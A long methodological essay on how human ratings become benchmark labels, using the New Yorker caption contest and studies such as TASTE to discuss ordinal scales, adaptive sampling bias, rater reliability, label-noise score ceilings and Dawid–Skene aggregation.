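In research on text generation, the bigger worry is that studies miss real differences. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, cite a review in which up to 84% of papers that used Likert scales wrongly treated them as evenly spaced. They fitted ordered-probit models to existing ratings of machine-written text and used them to simulate studies comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text. In every setting, an ordinal analysis detected the difference between the systems more often than an analysis of averages, and it did as well with about 50 texts as the analysis of averages did with 100.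 The size of this advantage is partly due to the set-up, because the simulated ratings came from the same kind of model that the ordinal analysis assumes. The result still matters for teams that compare two systems with three ratings per text, which is close to common practice.

Psychologists face almost the same task as benchmark makers when they publish *norms*, which are typical ratings for large sets of words or pictures. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* (Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 items with 25 ratings each on a five-point scale. It arranged the thresholds in five ways, such as crowding them towards one end of the scale or placing them so that raters favoured the extreme answers. Item averages were proportional to latent quality only when the thresholds were evenly spaced. Otherwise, averaging stretched some differences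 between items and shrank others. Cumulative link models, which include the ordered-probit model, recovered the differences under all five arrangements.

### When the mean gets the order right

Taylor and colleagues accept that averages may serve well enough for researchers who care only about the order of the items. The ordered-probit model itself shows why. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the expected average rating is

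1 + Φ(μ / σ) + Φ((μ − 1) / σ).

If all items have the same spread, this rises whenever μ rises, so averages put the items in the right order, apart from sampling error. Beyond that error, averages can invert the order only if spreads differ. An item halfway between the thresholds averages 2 whatever its spread, but spread matters more towards the ends of the scale. In another simulation, Taylor and colleagues gave items different spreads and found that a model that ignored the differences estimated the latent means about as accurately as one that allowed for them. However, their items lay around the middle of the scale, while most captions in the contest are near the bottom.

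Benchmarks based on choosing the better of two captions use only the captions' order. When the captions' average ratings are far apart, that order hardly depends on the numbers assigned to the ratings. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, the average caption scores 1.214 and captions in the top ten average 1.824. If two captions have these scores, a larger share of readers always found the higher-rated one at least somewhat funny. It could rank lower under another numbering only if fewer than 11% of its ratings were "funny" and more than 60% were "somewhat funny", which would be an odd pattern. The order of captions with similar averages can depend more on the numbering.

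Another defence of the mean is that a benchmark maker can promise to predict only the average rating on the contest's own 1–3 scale, without claiming that this average measures a latent quality. The average is then the target, and equal steps between ratings are part of its definition. Those equal steps become an assumption if the benchmark maker says that the caption with the higher average is funnier.

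The long dispute among statisticians is mostly about significance tests and remains unsettled. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, examined 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. They counted 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on ordinal data, compared with 10 uses of cumulative link models. Many other analyses used tests based on ranks. Those who defend averages are often defending scores that combine several related questions, as Rensis Likert himself recommended. Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that this defence doesn't extend to a single question, and Liddell and Kruschke argue that combining several questions doesn't solve the problem either. The contest asks a single question, so the usual defence doesn't cover it. A better argument for its averages is that benchmark labels need only the order of those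 averages.

### Crowding at the bottom of the scale

If "unfunny" counts as 1, "somewhat funny" as 2 and "funny" as 3, a caption that averages 1.214 must have between 79% and 89% "unfunny" ratings, depending on how the rest divide between the other two options. Even the crowd's favourites average below 2. For a caption averaging 1.824, at most 41% of the ratings can be "funny", and as many as 59% may be "unfunny".

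In a newsletter interview reproduced in the blog post *New Yorker Yacks and Yucks*, Rachel Aster Perlman, the magazine's deputy cartoon editor, confirms that readers mainly click "unfunny". She jokes that this is because they are cruel and self-serving. Self-interest may play a part, since a rater who has entered the contest gains if rival captions do badly. In the ordered-probit model, a harsh crowd has high thresholds, so low averages may show that raters are reluctant to click "funny" rather than that the captions are poor.

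When most of an item's ratings are already the lowest answer, its average can't fall much further, which is called a *floor effect*. The table shows the average ratings of captions whose latent means are one unit apart, with a spread of 1 and thresholds at 0 and 1.

| Latent mean | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

The first one-unit step in latent quality raises the average rating by 0.02, and the last raises it by 0.68. A weak pun and an entry full of typos can both average near 1.00, although almost anyone would prefer the pun. Equal gaps in average ratings can also reflect different gaps in quality. A rise from 1.02 to 1.18 takes a full unit of latent quality, but an equal rise from 1.66 takes only about a quarter of a unit. Using rating gaps to measure how much better one caption is than another therefore underestimates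 the differences among weak captions.

Mankoff and colleagues note that many captions in the contest average close to the minimum, so their ratings vary very little. Taylor and colleagues warn against reading this as strong agreement among readers, because ratings near the end of a scale have little room to vary. The small variance means it takes fewer ratings to establish that a caption's average is low. But thousands of captions have averages in a narrow range, so a small sampling error can move one of them hundreds of places in the ranking.

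A high rank doesn't imply a high rating. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* compares two successive contests from March 2016. In the first, 3% of captions averaged at least 1.5, and only 8 came within 20% of the best. In the second, fewer than 0.1% reached 1.5, but 187 came within 20% of the best. The first contest had a few captions well ahead of many decent ones, while the second had many weak captions with similar ratings. Contests at the time usually drew about 5,000 entries. At that size, fewer than five captions in the second contest would have reached 1.5, so at least half of its top ten would have averaged less. A caption can average below 1.5 only if a majority of readers called it unfunny.

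Rank-based labels don't show whether a caption was good or merely the best available that week. The right answer in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* comes from a contest's top ten, which is legitimate because the question asks for the funniest caption, but readers may not have thought it was funny. The magazine also uses rankings to choose its finalists. According to Perlman, the editors consult roughly the top hundred captions in the readers' ranking, so they end up with three finalists even in a weak week.

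### Other ways to summarise the ratings

Benchmark makers could replace the mean with another summary, but the alternatives can give sharply different results. In a slightly changed version of the example, captions A and B both receive all three answers. Caption A gets 78% unfunny, 4% somewhat funny and 18% funny, and caption B gets 62%, 36% and 2%.

| Summary | Caption A | Caption B | Better caption |
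|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1.40 | 1.40 | Tie |
| Share funny | 18% | 2% | A |
| Share at least somewhat funny | 22% | 38% | B |
| Median answer | Unfunny | Unfunny | Tie |
| Latent mean | −5.4 | −0.2 | B |

The share of "funny" ratings suits a benchmark about jokes that make people laugh, because it ignores mild approval. If the benchmark is about avoiding unfunny captions, the share of readers who found a caption at least somewhat funny is a better fit, since it counts mild approval in full. Both shares are easy to explain, and neither requires an assumption about how far apart the answers are. But each merges two of the three answers, and with captions as unpopular as these, the share of "funny" ratings may depend on just a few responses.

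The median is appropriate for an ordinal scale but almost useless here. Any caption with a mean rating below 1.5 has a median rating of "unfunny", so at least 97% of the captions in the stronger of the two March 2016 contests tie.

The latent mean looks like the most principled choice, but it handles caption A badly. Hardly anyone gave A the middle answer, so its estimated spread is very large, almost 7, and its latent mean is −5.4. A caption that 95% of readers call unfunny, 4% somewhat funny and 1% funny has a latent mean of −2.4, so it ranks well above A, even though 18% of readers found A funny. A pun that some readers get and others miss could easily produce ratings like A's, and a single bell curve describes such an audience badly. Researchers can reduce the problem by assuming that all captions have the same spread, or by pulling extreme estimates of spread towards the average. With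 the second method, the ranking depends partly on how strongly they pull the estimates.

Reporting the full distribution avoids all these choices. Taylor and colleagues describe ratings of how masculine or feminine words seem, in which "bridegroom" and "occurrence" both average close to the neutral midpoint. Only the distributions show that raters agree that "occurrence" is neutral but disagree about "bridegroom".

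Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, use the distributions of responses to decide whether comparing averages makes sense. In an invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. The students have the higher average, but more Marines than students are always sad (30 versus 20) and more are never sad (40 versus 5). Schnuerch and colleagues consider it misleading to conclude from the averages that students are sadder. They would compare averages only under *stochastic dominance*, where one group has at least as large a share of responses at or above every point on the scale as the other. They also provide a statistical test of whether the data support dominance, since a sample can show it by chance.

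One caption stochastically dominates another if it is at least equal on both shares and higher on at least one. Benchmark makers could keep only the pairs that pass this test, and then no choice of numbers for the answers could reverse a label. But they would lose many close pairs and captions that divide readers, which may be among the most interesting jokes. For pairs with a large gap in average rating, the test would probably change very little, and the ordinary mean is good enough.

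### Raters who use the scale differently

Readers have different thresholds, though so far we have treated them as the same. One reader clicks "funny" at the first smile and another only after laughing aloud. If both rated every caption, the difference would add about the same amount to each caption's total and would seldom affect the order. But readers of the contest see different captions, so a caption can rank lower because harsher readers happened to rate it. With enough randomly assigned readers, these differences mostly average out.

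A common correction is to convert each person's ratings to z-scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Taylor and colleagues find that this corrects for general harshness but not for the uneven spacing of the answers. It would also work poorly for the contest. If 80% of clicks are "unfunny" and clicks are independent, about one in nine visitors who rate ten captions will click "unfunny" every time. Their standard deviation is zero, so their z-scores are undefined.

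The alternative is to estimate item quality and rater harshness together in a cumulative link model. Taylor and colleagues simulated 100 people who each rated 25 of 100 items. Estimating each person's harshness made the item estimates more accurate, mostly by correcting the overall size of the differences between items rather than their relative positions. The benefit was largest when people differed more than items did, and the correction did no harm otherwise. The contest's data would allow something similar, because NEXT gives each visitor an ID and stores it with every response. But a returning reader gets a new ID, so researchers could estimate harshness only within a single visit. All these corrections assume that raters differ in harshness, so they do not help when raters differ in taste.

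### The influence of surrounding items

A reader's thresholds can also move during a session. *How to Win The New Yorker Cartoon Caption Contest*, by eight-time winner Lawrence Wood, gives an example. In a contest with nearly 5,000 entries, "Don't worry, you'll be running in no time" came third, while an otherwise identical entry with "up and running" instead of "running" came 1,221st.

Wood thinks the shorter wording is better, but he also blames the rating process. A reader who has already seen the best version of a joke is likely to dismiss a slightly weaker one as unfunny. The website then shows the weaker version less often, which gives it little chance to recover. This is one contestant's explanation of one pair of captions, and no experiment here tests it. If he is right, the second caption's rating is low partly because it resembles a caption readers had already seen.

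That would be a problem for rank-based benchmarks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* draws its wrong answers from ranks close to 1,221st, so a near-copy of a top-ten caption could appear among them. A model that correctly rated the two captions as about equally funny would still have to guess which one counts as the right answer.

### Mean opinion scores for speech and images

Engineers who test telephone lines, synthetic voices and image compression have long relied on averaged ratings. In the standard listening test of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, people hear a short sample and rate it bad (1), poor (2), fair (3), good (4) or excellent (5). The average of these numbers is the *mean opinion score*. Tests of pictures and video often use the same five words.

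Averaging speech ratings assumes equal steps, as it does in the caption contest, but listeners may not hear the step from "poor" to "fair" as equal to the step from "good" to "excellent". Crowding hides differences in both cases, though speech ratings tend to crowd at the top of the scale and caption ratings at the bottom. The best synthetic voices now sound so much like recordings of people that many listeners call both excellent.

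Ratings also depend on the surrounding items. People tend to spread their answers over whatever range of quality they hear, so a voice may score 4.2 in a test full of poor voices and 3.6 among excellent ones. Scores from separate tests are not directly comparable, even though both run from 1 to 5. Careful testers include the same reference samples in every test, such as a clean recording and a deliberately damaged one, and judge the new samples against those. This doesn't work for the caption contest, because a caption written for one cartoon makes little sense under another. If the best captions average 1.9 one week and 1.5 the next, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the jokes got worse or the readers got stricter.

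## How many ratings an item needs and which items get them

A caption in the top 5% of a contest has almost ten times as many ratings as one in the bottom half (about 821 versus 85), because the website is designed to collect more ratings for the top captions. Their averages are therefore much more precise, so a benchmark maker can trust them more as labels.

### The standard error of an average

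Suppose n readers rate a caption independently, and their ratings have a standard deviation of σ around the average that the caption would reach in the long run. The variances of independent ratings add up, so the sum of the n ratings has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error of the average is the square root of that:

SE = σ / √n.

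If 81% of readers call a caption unfunny, 16.5% call it somewhat funny and 2.5% call it funny, its average rating is 1.215, almost exactly the average for the whole dataset, and the standard deviation is about 0.47. The standard error of the caption's average is about 0.05 with 85 ratings and would be about 0.016 with 821. The observed average is within two standard errors of the long-run average about 95% of the time.

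Readers disagree more about the best captions, so a top-ten caption is likely to have a standard error of about 0.027, rather than 0.016, after the same number of ratings.

The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes four times as many. The difference between two captions' averages has a larger standard error than either average, because their variances add. If each caption has 85 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.47, the standard error of the difference is 0.072. If one caption leads by 0.05 and all true differences were equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 24% chance that the other is really better.

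### How the website chooses captions to show

The site uses *adaptive sampling*, choosing which captions to show next based on the ratings so far. Some captions therefore get more ratings than others. According to Zhang and colleagues, the site does this to find the best captions efficiently and to keep readers interested, since most of a random selection would be unfunny.

The site's rule is a version of the *upper confidence bound* algorithm. For each caption, the software takes the average so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

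index = average so far + √(2 ln(4N²) / N),

where N is the number of ratings the caption already has. The software then shows the caption with the highest index. Here are three invented captions partway through a contest.

| Caption | Ratings so far | Average so far | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| Q | 85 | 1.30 | 0.49 | 1.79 |
| R | 821 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 1.99 |

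The next reader sees P, which has the lowest average, because ten ratings aren't enough to rule out that it is very good. The software then updates P's average and count and recalculates its index. If P keeps averaging about 1.2, its index falls below R's after roughly 25 ratings, and R gets the next reader. Q gets no readers as long as R's average stays at 1.8, because R's index then can't fall to Q's 1.79, however many people rate R.

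The real site must have spread its ratings more evenly than the formula would. In a contest whose best caption averages 1.9, the formula would stop showing a caption averaging 1.1 after about 24 ratings, yet captions in the bottom half received around 85. Zhang and colleagues mention that the software had to send captions to readers in batches and handle many readers at once, so it often can't have been working from the latest averages. They also used a second version of the algorithm in some contests, and the dataset records which version each contest used.

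Adaptive sampling makes sense for a magazine that needs three finalists. A caption that averages 1.82 has a standard error of 0.027 after 821 ratings, but would have one of 0.068 with an equal share of about 130. The standard error of an ordinary caption is higher under adaptive sampling, but only rises from 0.041 to 0.051. Benchmark makers who need the top captions also benefit, while those who use captions from the middle or bottom of the ranking get less precise averages than equal sharing would have given them.

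### Averages that are too low and winners that are too high

Adaptive sampling can also bias the averages, even if every reader answers honestly. Suppose half of all readers find a caption funny and half find it unfunny, so its true average is 2. The site shows the caption once, and shows it a second time only if the first reader found it funny. Half the time the first reader says "unfunny" and the average stays at 1. A quarter of the time both readers say "funny", for an average of 3, and a quarter of the time the second reader disagrees with the first, for an average of 2. The expected average is

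½ × 1 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 1.75,

which is lower than the true value. If a caption starts with bad luck, the site stops showing it and its average stays low. If it starts with good luck, it gets more ratings, and they pull its average back down.

The effect is smaller when captions have more ratings. If the site collected 85 ratings for each of many equally good captions, dropped the half with the lower averages and showed the rest until they had 821, the dropped captions would average 0.041 too low and the others 0.004 too high. This assumes that each caption's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.47. The real rule works more gradually, so these numbers only indicate the likely size of the problem. An error of 0.04 is trivial next to the gap between a top-ten caption and an ordinary one, but it could easily reverse the order of two mediocre captions.

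The caption with the highest observed average tends to have the opposite error. Its score is too high, because it has probably been lucky as well as good. If ten captions all have a true average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.77, the highest observed average will be about 1.93 with 85 ratings each and about 1.84 with 821 each. Adaptive sampling reduces this error at the top of the ranking because it gives extra ratings to the leading captions, which corrects the scores of those that were lucky. The error also grows with the number of captions. The highest average among 1,000 equally good captions is about 3.2 standard errors too high, compared with 1.5 among ten.

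A benchmark that pairs a top caption with a low-ranked rival is exposed to both errors, and both exaggerate the gap between the two captions. The usual standard error accounts for neither, because it assumes that the number of ratings was fixed in advance and that the captions were not chosen by their averages. The cleanest solution is to choose captions using one set of ratings and then estimate their quality from a fresh set of a fixed size. An alternative that needs no new ratings is to compare captions on, say, the first 20 ratings each received, provided that every caption got at least 20. This removes the bias from early stopping but doubles the standard error of an ordinary caption to about 0.105.

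### From one rater to a hundred

How small a standard error needs to be depends on how much the items differ. An error of 0.05 hardly matters when captions typically differ by 0.5, but matters a lot when the typical difference is also 0.05.

Let V be the variance of the items' true averages, and σ² the variance of individual ratings around them. The reliability of a single rater is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

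ρ = V / (V + σ²).

Averaging k raters divides σ² by k and leaves V unchanged, so the reliability of the average is V / (V + σ²/k). Expressed in terms of ρ, this becomes the *Spearman–Brown formula*:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Suppose a single rater's reliability is only 0.12.

| Raters per item | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

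These values are also the correlations to expect between the averages of two separate groups of raters. Two groups of 100 would rank the captions almost identically, even though two individuals would barely agree about which are better. The number of raters needed rises steeply at high reliabilities. A reliability of 0.8 takes about 30 raters per item, 0.9 takes 66, and 0.95 takes about 140.

Single-rater reliability is specific to a set of items, and it falls as the items become more alike. For example, a set of weak captions might have true averages with a standard deviation of only 0.05. With σ = 0.47 and 85 ratings each, V is 0.0025 and σ²/k is 0.0026, so the reliability is about 0.49. In a pool where single-rater reliability is 0.12, 85 ratings each would give 0.92. A reliability calculated for a whole contest therefore doesn't apply to a benchmark built from its close pairs.

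### The highest score a model can expect

When two averages become a label for a pair, errors in the averages can make the label wrong. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels are scattered over the pairs at random. A model with true accuracy a can match a label by choosing the better caption where the label is right, or by choosing the worse caption where the label is wrong. Its expected score is

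S = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a = 0.90 and e = 0.15, this gives 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. A model with perfect judgement would score 1 − e, or 0.85, which is the benchmark's *score ceiling*. Label errors also multiply the true gap between two models by 1 − 2e. A model with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.71, so it would appear seven points behind the first model instead of ten.

A model's true accuracy can't be reliably calculated from its score by reversing the formula, because label errors are concentrated in close pairs, which models also find hardest. Suppose 70% of pairs are clear and correctly labelled, while the other 30% are so close that their labels are effectively random. The share of wrong labels is again 15%. A model that gets every clear pair right and guesses on the close ones has a true accuracy of 0.85 and also scores 0.85, whereas the formula gives a score of 0.745 for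 that accuracy. The ceiling for perfect judgement is 0.85 whether the errors are concentrated in close pairs or spread evenly.

A model can exceed the ceiling if the label errors follow a pattern it can learn. If the labels favour short captions, a model that has picked up the same preference will match even the wrong labels. A score above the ceiling could also come from luck or an overestimate of e.

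A model can score higher than the average human accuracy that papers often report next to the models' scores. Suppose 60% of readers prefer caption A, and the label correctly records A as the crowd's choice. A randomly chosen reader matches the label 60% of the time, but a model that correctly predicts the majority's preference can match it every time. In Zhang and colleagues' test of judges, GPT-4 Turbo picked the higher-ranked group of captions 77.5% of the time, paid crowd workers less than 60% of the time, and a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* 94% of the time. The workers' accuracy measures how well one ordinary person predicts the crowd's choice.

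### More items or more ratings per item

A team with a fixed budget can collect many ratings for a few items or a few ratings for many items. The better choice depends on what the team wants to estimate.

Suppose a team has money for 3,300 votes on pairs of captions, and in every pair 70% of people prefer the better caption. Each pair's label is the majority vote. The team uses these labels to score two models whose true accuracies are 90% and 80%. The last column shows the expected gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, assuming the scores are independent.

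| Votes per pair | Pairs | Wrong labels | Expected scores | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,300 | 30% | 66% and 62% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 22% | 73% and 67% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 660 | 16% | 77% and 70% | 2.8 |
| 11 | 300 | 8% | 84% and 75% | 2.6 |

With one vote per pair, nearly a third of the labels are wrong and both models get mediocre scores. Using one vote per pair is still the best way to find out which model is better, because the extra pairs more than make up for the extra errors. More votes per pair bring the scores closer to the true accuracies, which helps a team that wants to report how accurate a model is.

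Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reach a similar conclusion for machine translation. Given a fixed budget, they recommend one rating per translation on as many documents as possible rather than two ratings on half as many. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation of 181 documents by 15 English–German systems and 13 English–Chinese systems. Riley and colleagues drew samples from these ratings to simulate repeated studies, and counted how often a second study put systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference.

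To see why, let D be the variance in a system's scores between documents, and R the variance between ratings of the same document. If N documents get K ratings each, the system's average score has a variance of (D + R/K) / N. The total number of ratings is B = NK, so this equals

(KD + R) / B.

Riley and colleagues write that the best number of ratings per document (K) depends on whether raters or documents add more noise. In this simple model, increasing K at a fixed budget never makes the estimate more precise, whichever adds more noise. The size of the advantage from using one rating per document depends on the noise from documents.

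The model does assume that no system gets an unusually harsh rater. To guard against this, Riley and colleagues recommend that one person rate all the systems' translations of a document and that raters share the work equally. Individual quirks also averaged out quickly in their data. The rank correlation between two translators' orderings of the systems averaged only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but was 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated.

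*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It used datasets with several ratings per item, and simulations fitted to them, to find the fewest total ratings needed to compare models reliably while accounting for disagreement between raters. For every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and the design with the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Metrics more sensitive to the full distribution of answers did better with more raters per item.

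For example, suppose 60% of people would call each of many captions funny. Model A correctly predicts 60% for every caption, and model B predicts 100%. The team scores each model by the average distance between its prediction and the observed share. With one rater per caption, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. Model A's average error is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while model B's is only 0.40, so the less accurate model gets the better score. Adding captions only makes this wrong result more certain. With ten raters per caption, model A's error falls to about 0.12 and model B's stays at 0.40.

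The choice of metric matters as much as the number of raters here. If the team squares the distances before averaging, model A wins even with one rater per caption, by 0.24 to 0.40. This fits Pandita and colleagues' finding that the trade-off depends on the metric and may not exist for some metrics.

So the two recommendations don't conflict. Riley and colleagues want to rank systems by their average scores, and each additional document adds information about those averages. Pandita and colleagues include metrics that depend on how raters' opinions of each item are split, which can't be measured from one rating. The magazine also needs many ratings per item, to choose among particular captions. Someone who only wants to know which of two models better predicts the crowd could use far more pairs with far fewer ratings each, if more pairs are available.

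### How many votes it takes to see a small preference

The same arithmetic applies when people vote directly between two models' answers. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures a preference by its margin δ, the distance between a model's win rate and 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

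votes, not counting ties. The constant comes from the normal distribution. The significance level requires a result 1.96 standard errors from 50%, and 90% power requires another 1.28. Their sum is 3.24, its square is about 10.5, and a single vote near 50% has a variance of ¼.

| True win rate | 80% | 70% | 60% | 56% | 55% | 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 29 | 66 | 263 | 731 | 1,052 | 6,575 |

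In Lee's example, detecting a win rate of 56% requires 731 votes, but comparisons on Chatbot Arena typically have 500 at most. A comparison of that size will often show no significant difference, and Lee warns against concluding from this that the two models are equally good.

Many comparisons need far fewer votes. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, the median margin is 0.32, which takes about 26 votes to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs have margins of 0.10 or less. The share is 14.2% in a dataset of votes on generated images and 41% in one on computer code. Lee writes in the introduction that margins up to 0.10 require at least 500 votes, but by Lee's own formula, a margin of 0.10 needs 263, and only margins of about 0.07 or less need 500 or more.

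Lee suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin and then calculating how many votes the full study needs, but a pilot of this size is too small to estimate the margin reliably. If a model wins 56% of 50 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The full study might need as few as 66 votes or many thousands, and the other model might be the better one. It seems safer to decide what size of difference would matter in practice and collect enough votes to detect it.

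Lee also considers whether evaluators could use fewer votes by choosing which prompts to test. If the difference between two models is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, Lee proves that no way of allocating the votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts. Concentrating on some prompts helps only if most of the difference lies there. Adaptive sampling works better in the caption contest because thousands of captions clearly have no chance of winning, and the site can stop collecting ratings for them.

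Wrong labels also increase the number of items a benchmark needs. If 15% of labels are wrong at random, gaps between models shrink to 0.7 times their true size, so detecting them takes about twice as many pairs (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2).

### What 92 pairs can show

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark for judging proposals in AI safety research, where nobody can look up which proposal is better. A model sees two proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of pairs. They estimate that human researchers would be right on 77%.

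The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,000 independent pairs. Fable 5 leads the runner-up, Kimi K3, by a single pair, with Kimi K3 scoring 59%.

Choosing the best of 19 models produces the same overstatement as choosing the highest-rated caption. If all 19 had guessed independently, the best score would be about 59.6% on average and the worst about 40.4%. The actual scores run from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 for guessing. The scores alone are therefore no evidence that any of the models can judge proposals.

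Baig and colleagues report some further evidence for Fable 5 in the full paper. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when they let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved in both tests. This makes pure luck less likely, but the two results aren't independent because both tests used the same 92 pairs.

The pairs also aren't independent. They involve just 50 proposals, and four of those appear in ten pairs each. Each label comes from a single researcher, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92. If that person overrated one of the frequent proposals, up to ten labels could be wrong as a result, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than 5.1 points. On the 52 pairs that don't include the four frequent proposals, Fable 5 scores 62% and the human estimate falls to 70%, a gap of 8 points with a standard error of about 9.

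To get better labels, Baig and colleagues had ten researchers score proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, overall agreement was 49%, but agreement among judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%. The benchmark keeps only confident judgements made after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. For pairs of proposals answering the same question, the two-point minimum raised agreement to 83% but left just 19 comparisons. Baig and colleagues chose these filters partly because they raised agreement in this dataset, so agreement on new proposals would probably be somewhat lower.

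The human figure of 77% is uncertain too. It comes from only 85 pairs, so its confidence interval is roughly 68% to 86%. It also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to limit repeated proposals. When they made part of that choice at random, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. It was 83% when they counted only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Nor is 77% the score ceiling. Suppose the researcher who supplied a label and the researcher who checks it are each right with probability a, and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

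a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77,

which gives a ≈ 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a model with perfect judgement would score about 87%. If the labels are more accurate than the checks, which is plausible because only the labels had to come from confident judgements, the ceiling is higher still.

The comparison between models and humans also favors the humans, because they discussed the proposals with a colleague before settling on their scores and the models did not. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

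## Combining raters who disagree

Raters may disagree because some make mistakes, such as missing a reference or clicking without reading, or because their tastes differ. If the disagreement comes from mistakes, the best label is the answer careful readers would agree on, and the problem is to work out which raters to trust. If it comes from taste, there is no such answer, and a rule that gives dissenters less weight favors the majority's taste. The ratings look the same in both cases, so choosing a method requires an assumption about why raters disagree.

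### Majority vote and Dawid–Skene

The simplest way to correct for raters' mistakes is a majority vote. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that this can work quite well when most raters are accurate and about equally so. It works less well when their accuracy varies. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 79% of the time. The team would do better to ignore the two weaker raters, but without an answer key it doesn't know which ones they are.

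In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the labels and the raters' error rates together. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes it as still a common baseline. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of videos labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, lays out the steps. The algorithm first guesses each label from the votes. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those guesses and uses the error rates to recompute the labels. It repeats these last two steps until the results barely change.

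Here are five invented raters and ten captions, with F for "funny" and a dash for "not funny".

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | F | F | F | – | – | – | – | – | F |
| B | F | F | F | F | – | – | – | – | – | F |
| C | F | F | – | – | – | F | – | F | – | – |
| D | F | – | F | F | – | – | F | – | F | – |
| E | – | F | F | – | F | – | – | – | F | – |

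A majority vote labels captions 1 to 4 funny and the other six not funny. A and B agree with the vote on every caption except caption 10, which they both call funny. C and E each call two of the first four captions funny and two of the other six. D calls three of the first four funny and two of the other six.

The algorithm now reconsiders caption 10, which A and B called funny and the other three did not. For each possible label, it multiplies the share of captions with that label by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did:

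funny: 0.4 × 1 × 1 × ½ × ¼ × ½ = 0.025,

not funny: 0.6 × ⅙ × ⅙ × ⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 0.005.

The probability that caption 10 is funny is therefore 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.005), or about 84%, and its label changes. That makes A and B look even more accurate, and after another round the probability is above 99%. In the end, C and E call 40% of the captions funny whether the captions are labeled funny or not, so their votes don't affect the labels.

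Two raters have overruled three because they agree with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* aptly calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". If C, D and E clicked carelessly, the result is a clear improvement on a majority vote. But the same table could come from five attentive people, two of whom share a sense of humour while the other three each have their own. The calculation would then treat A and B's shared taste as accuracy, because it assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed.

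### How a consistent minority loses its votes

Suppose 70% of a contest's readers have one taste and 30% have another. Of 100 captions, both groups find 20 funny and 40 unfunny. Another 20 are funny only to the larger group, and the last 20 only to the smaller group. Three randomly chosen readers vote on each caption, and every reader applies their own taste without mistakes.

On the 40 disputed captions, a majority vote gives the smaller group's verdict whenever at least two of the three readers belong to that group, which happens 21.6% of the time. Dawid–Skene starts from these majority labels, which readers in the smaller group match less often. After one update, a single reader from the larger group outweighs two from the smaller. By the end, the algorithm gives the smaller group's verdict on only the 2.7% of disputed captions that no reader from the larger group saw. It estimates that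 the larger group is perfectly accurate, and that readers in the smaller group recognise only 55% of the funny captions and wrongly call 30% of the others funny. A team that used these estimates to remove bad raters would remove people who had followed the instructions exactly.

The example assumes that everyone rates enough captions for the algorithm to estimate their error rates well. Estimating them well would be difficult in the real contest, because with three possible answers the algorithm has to estimate six separate numbers for each reader, and it would have only the clicks from one visit.

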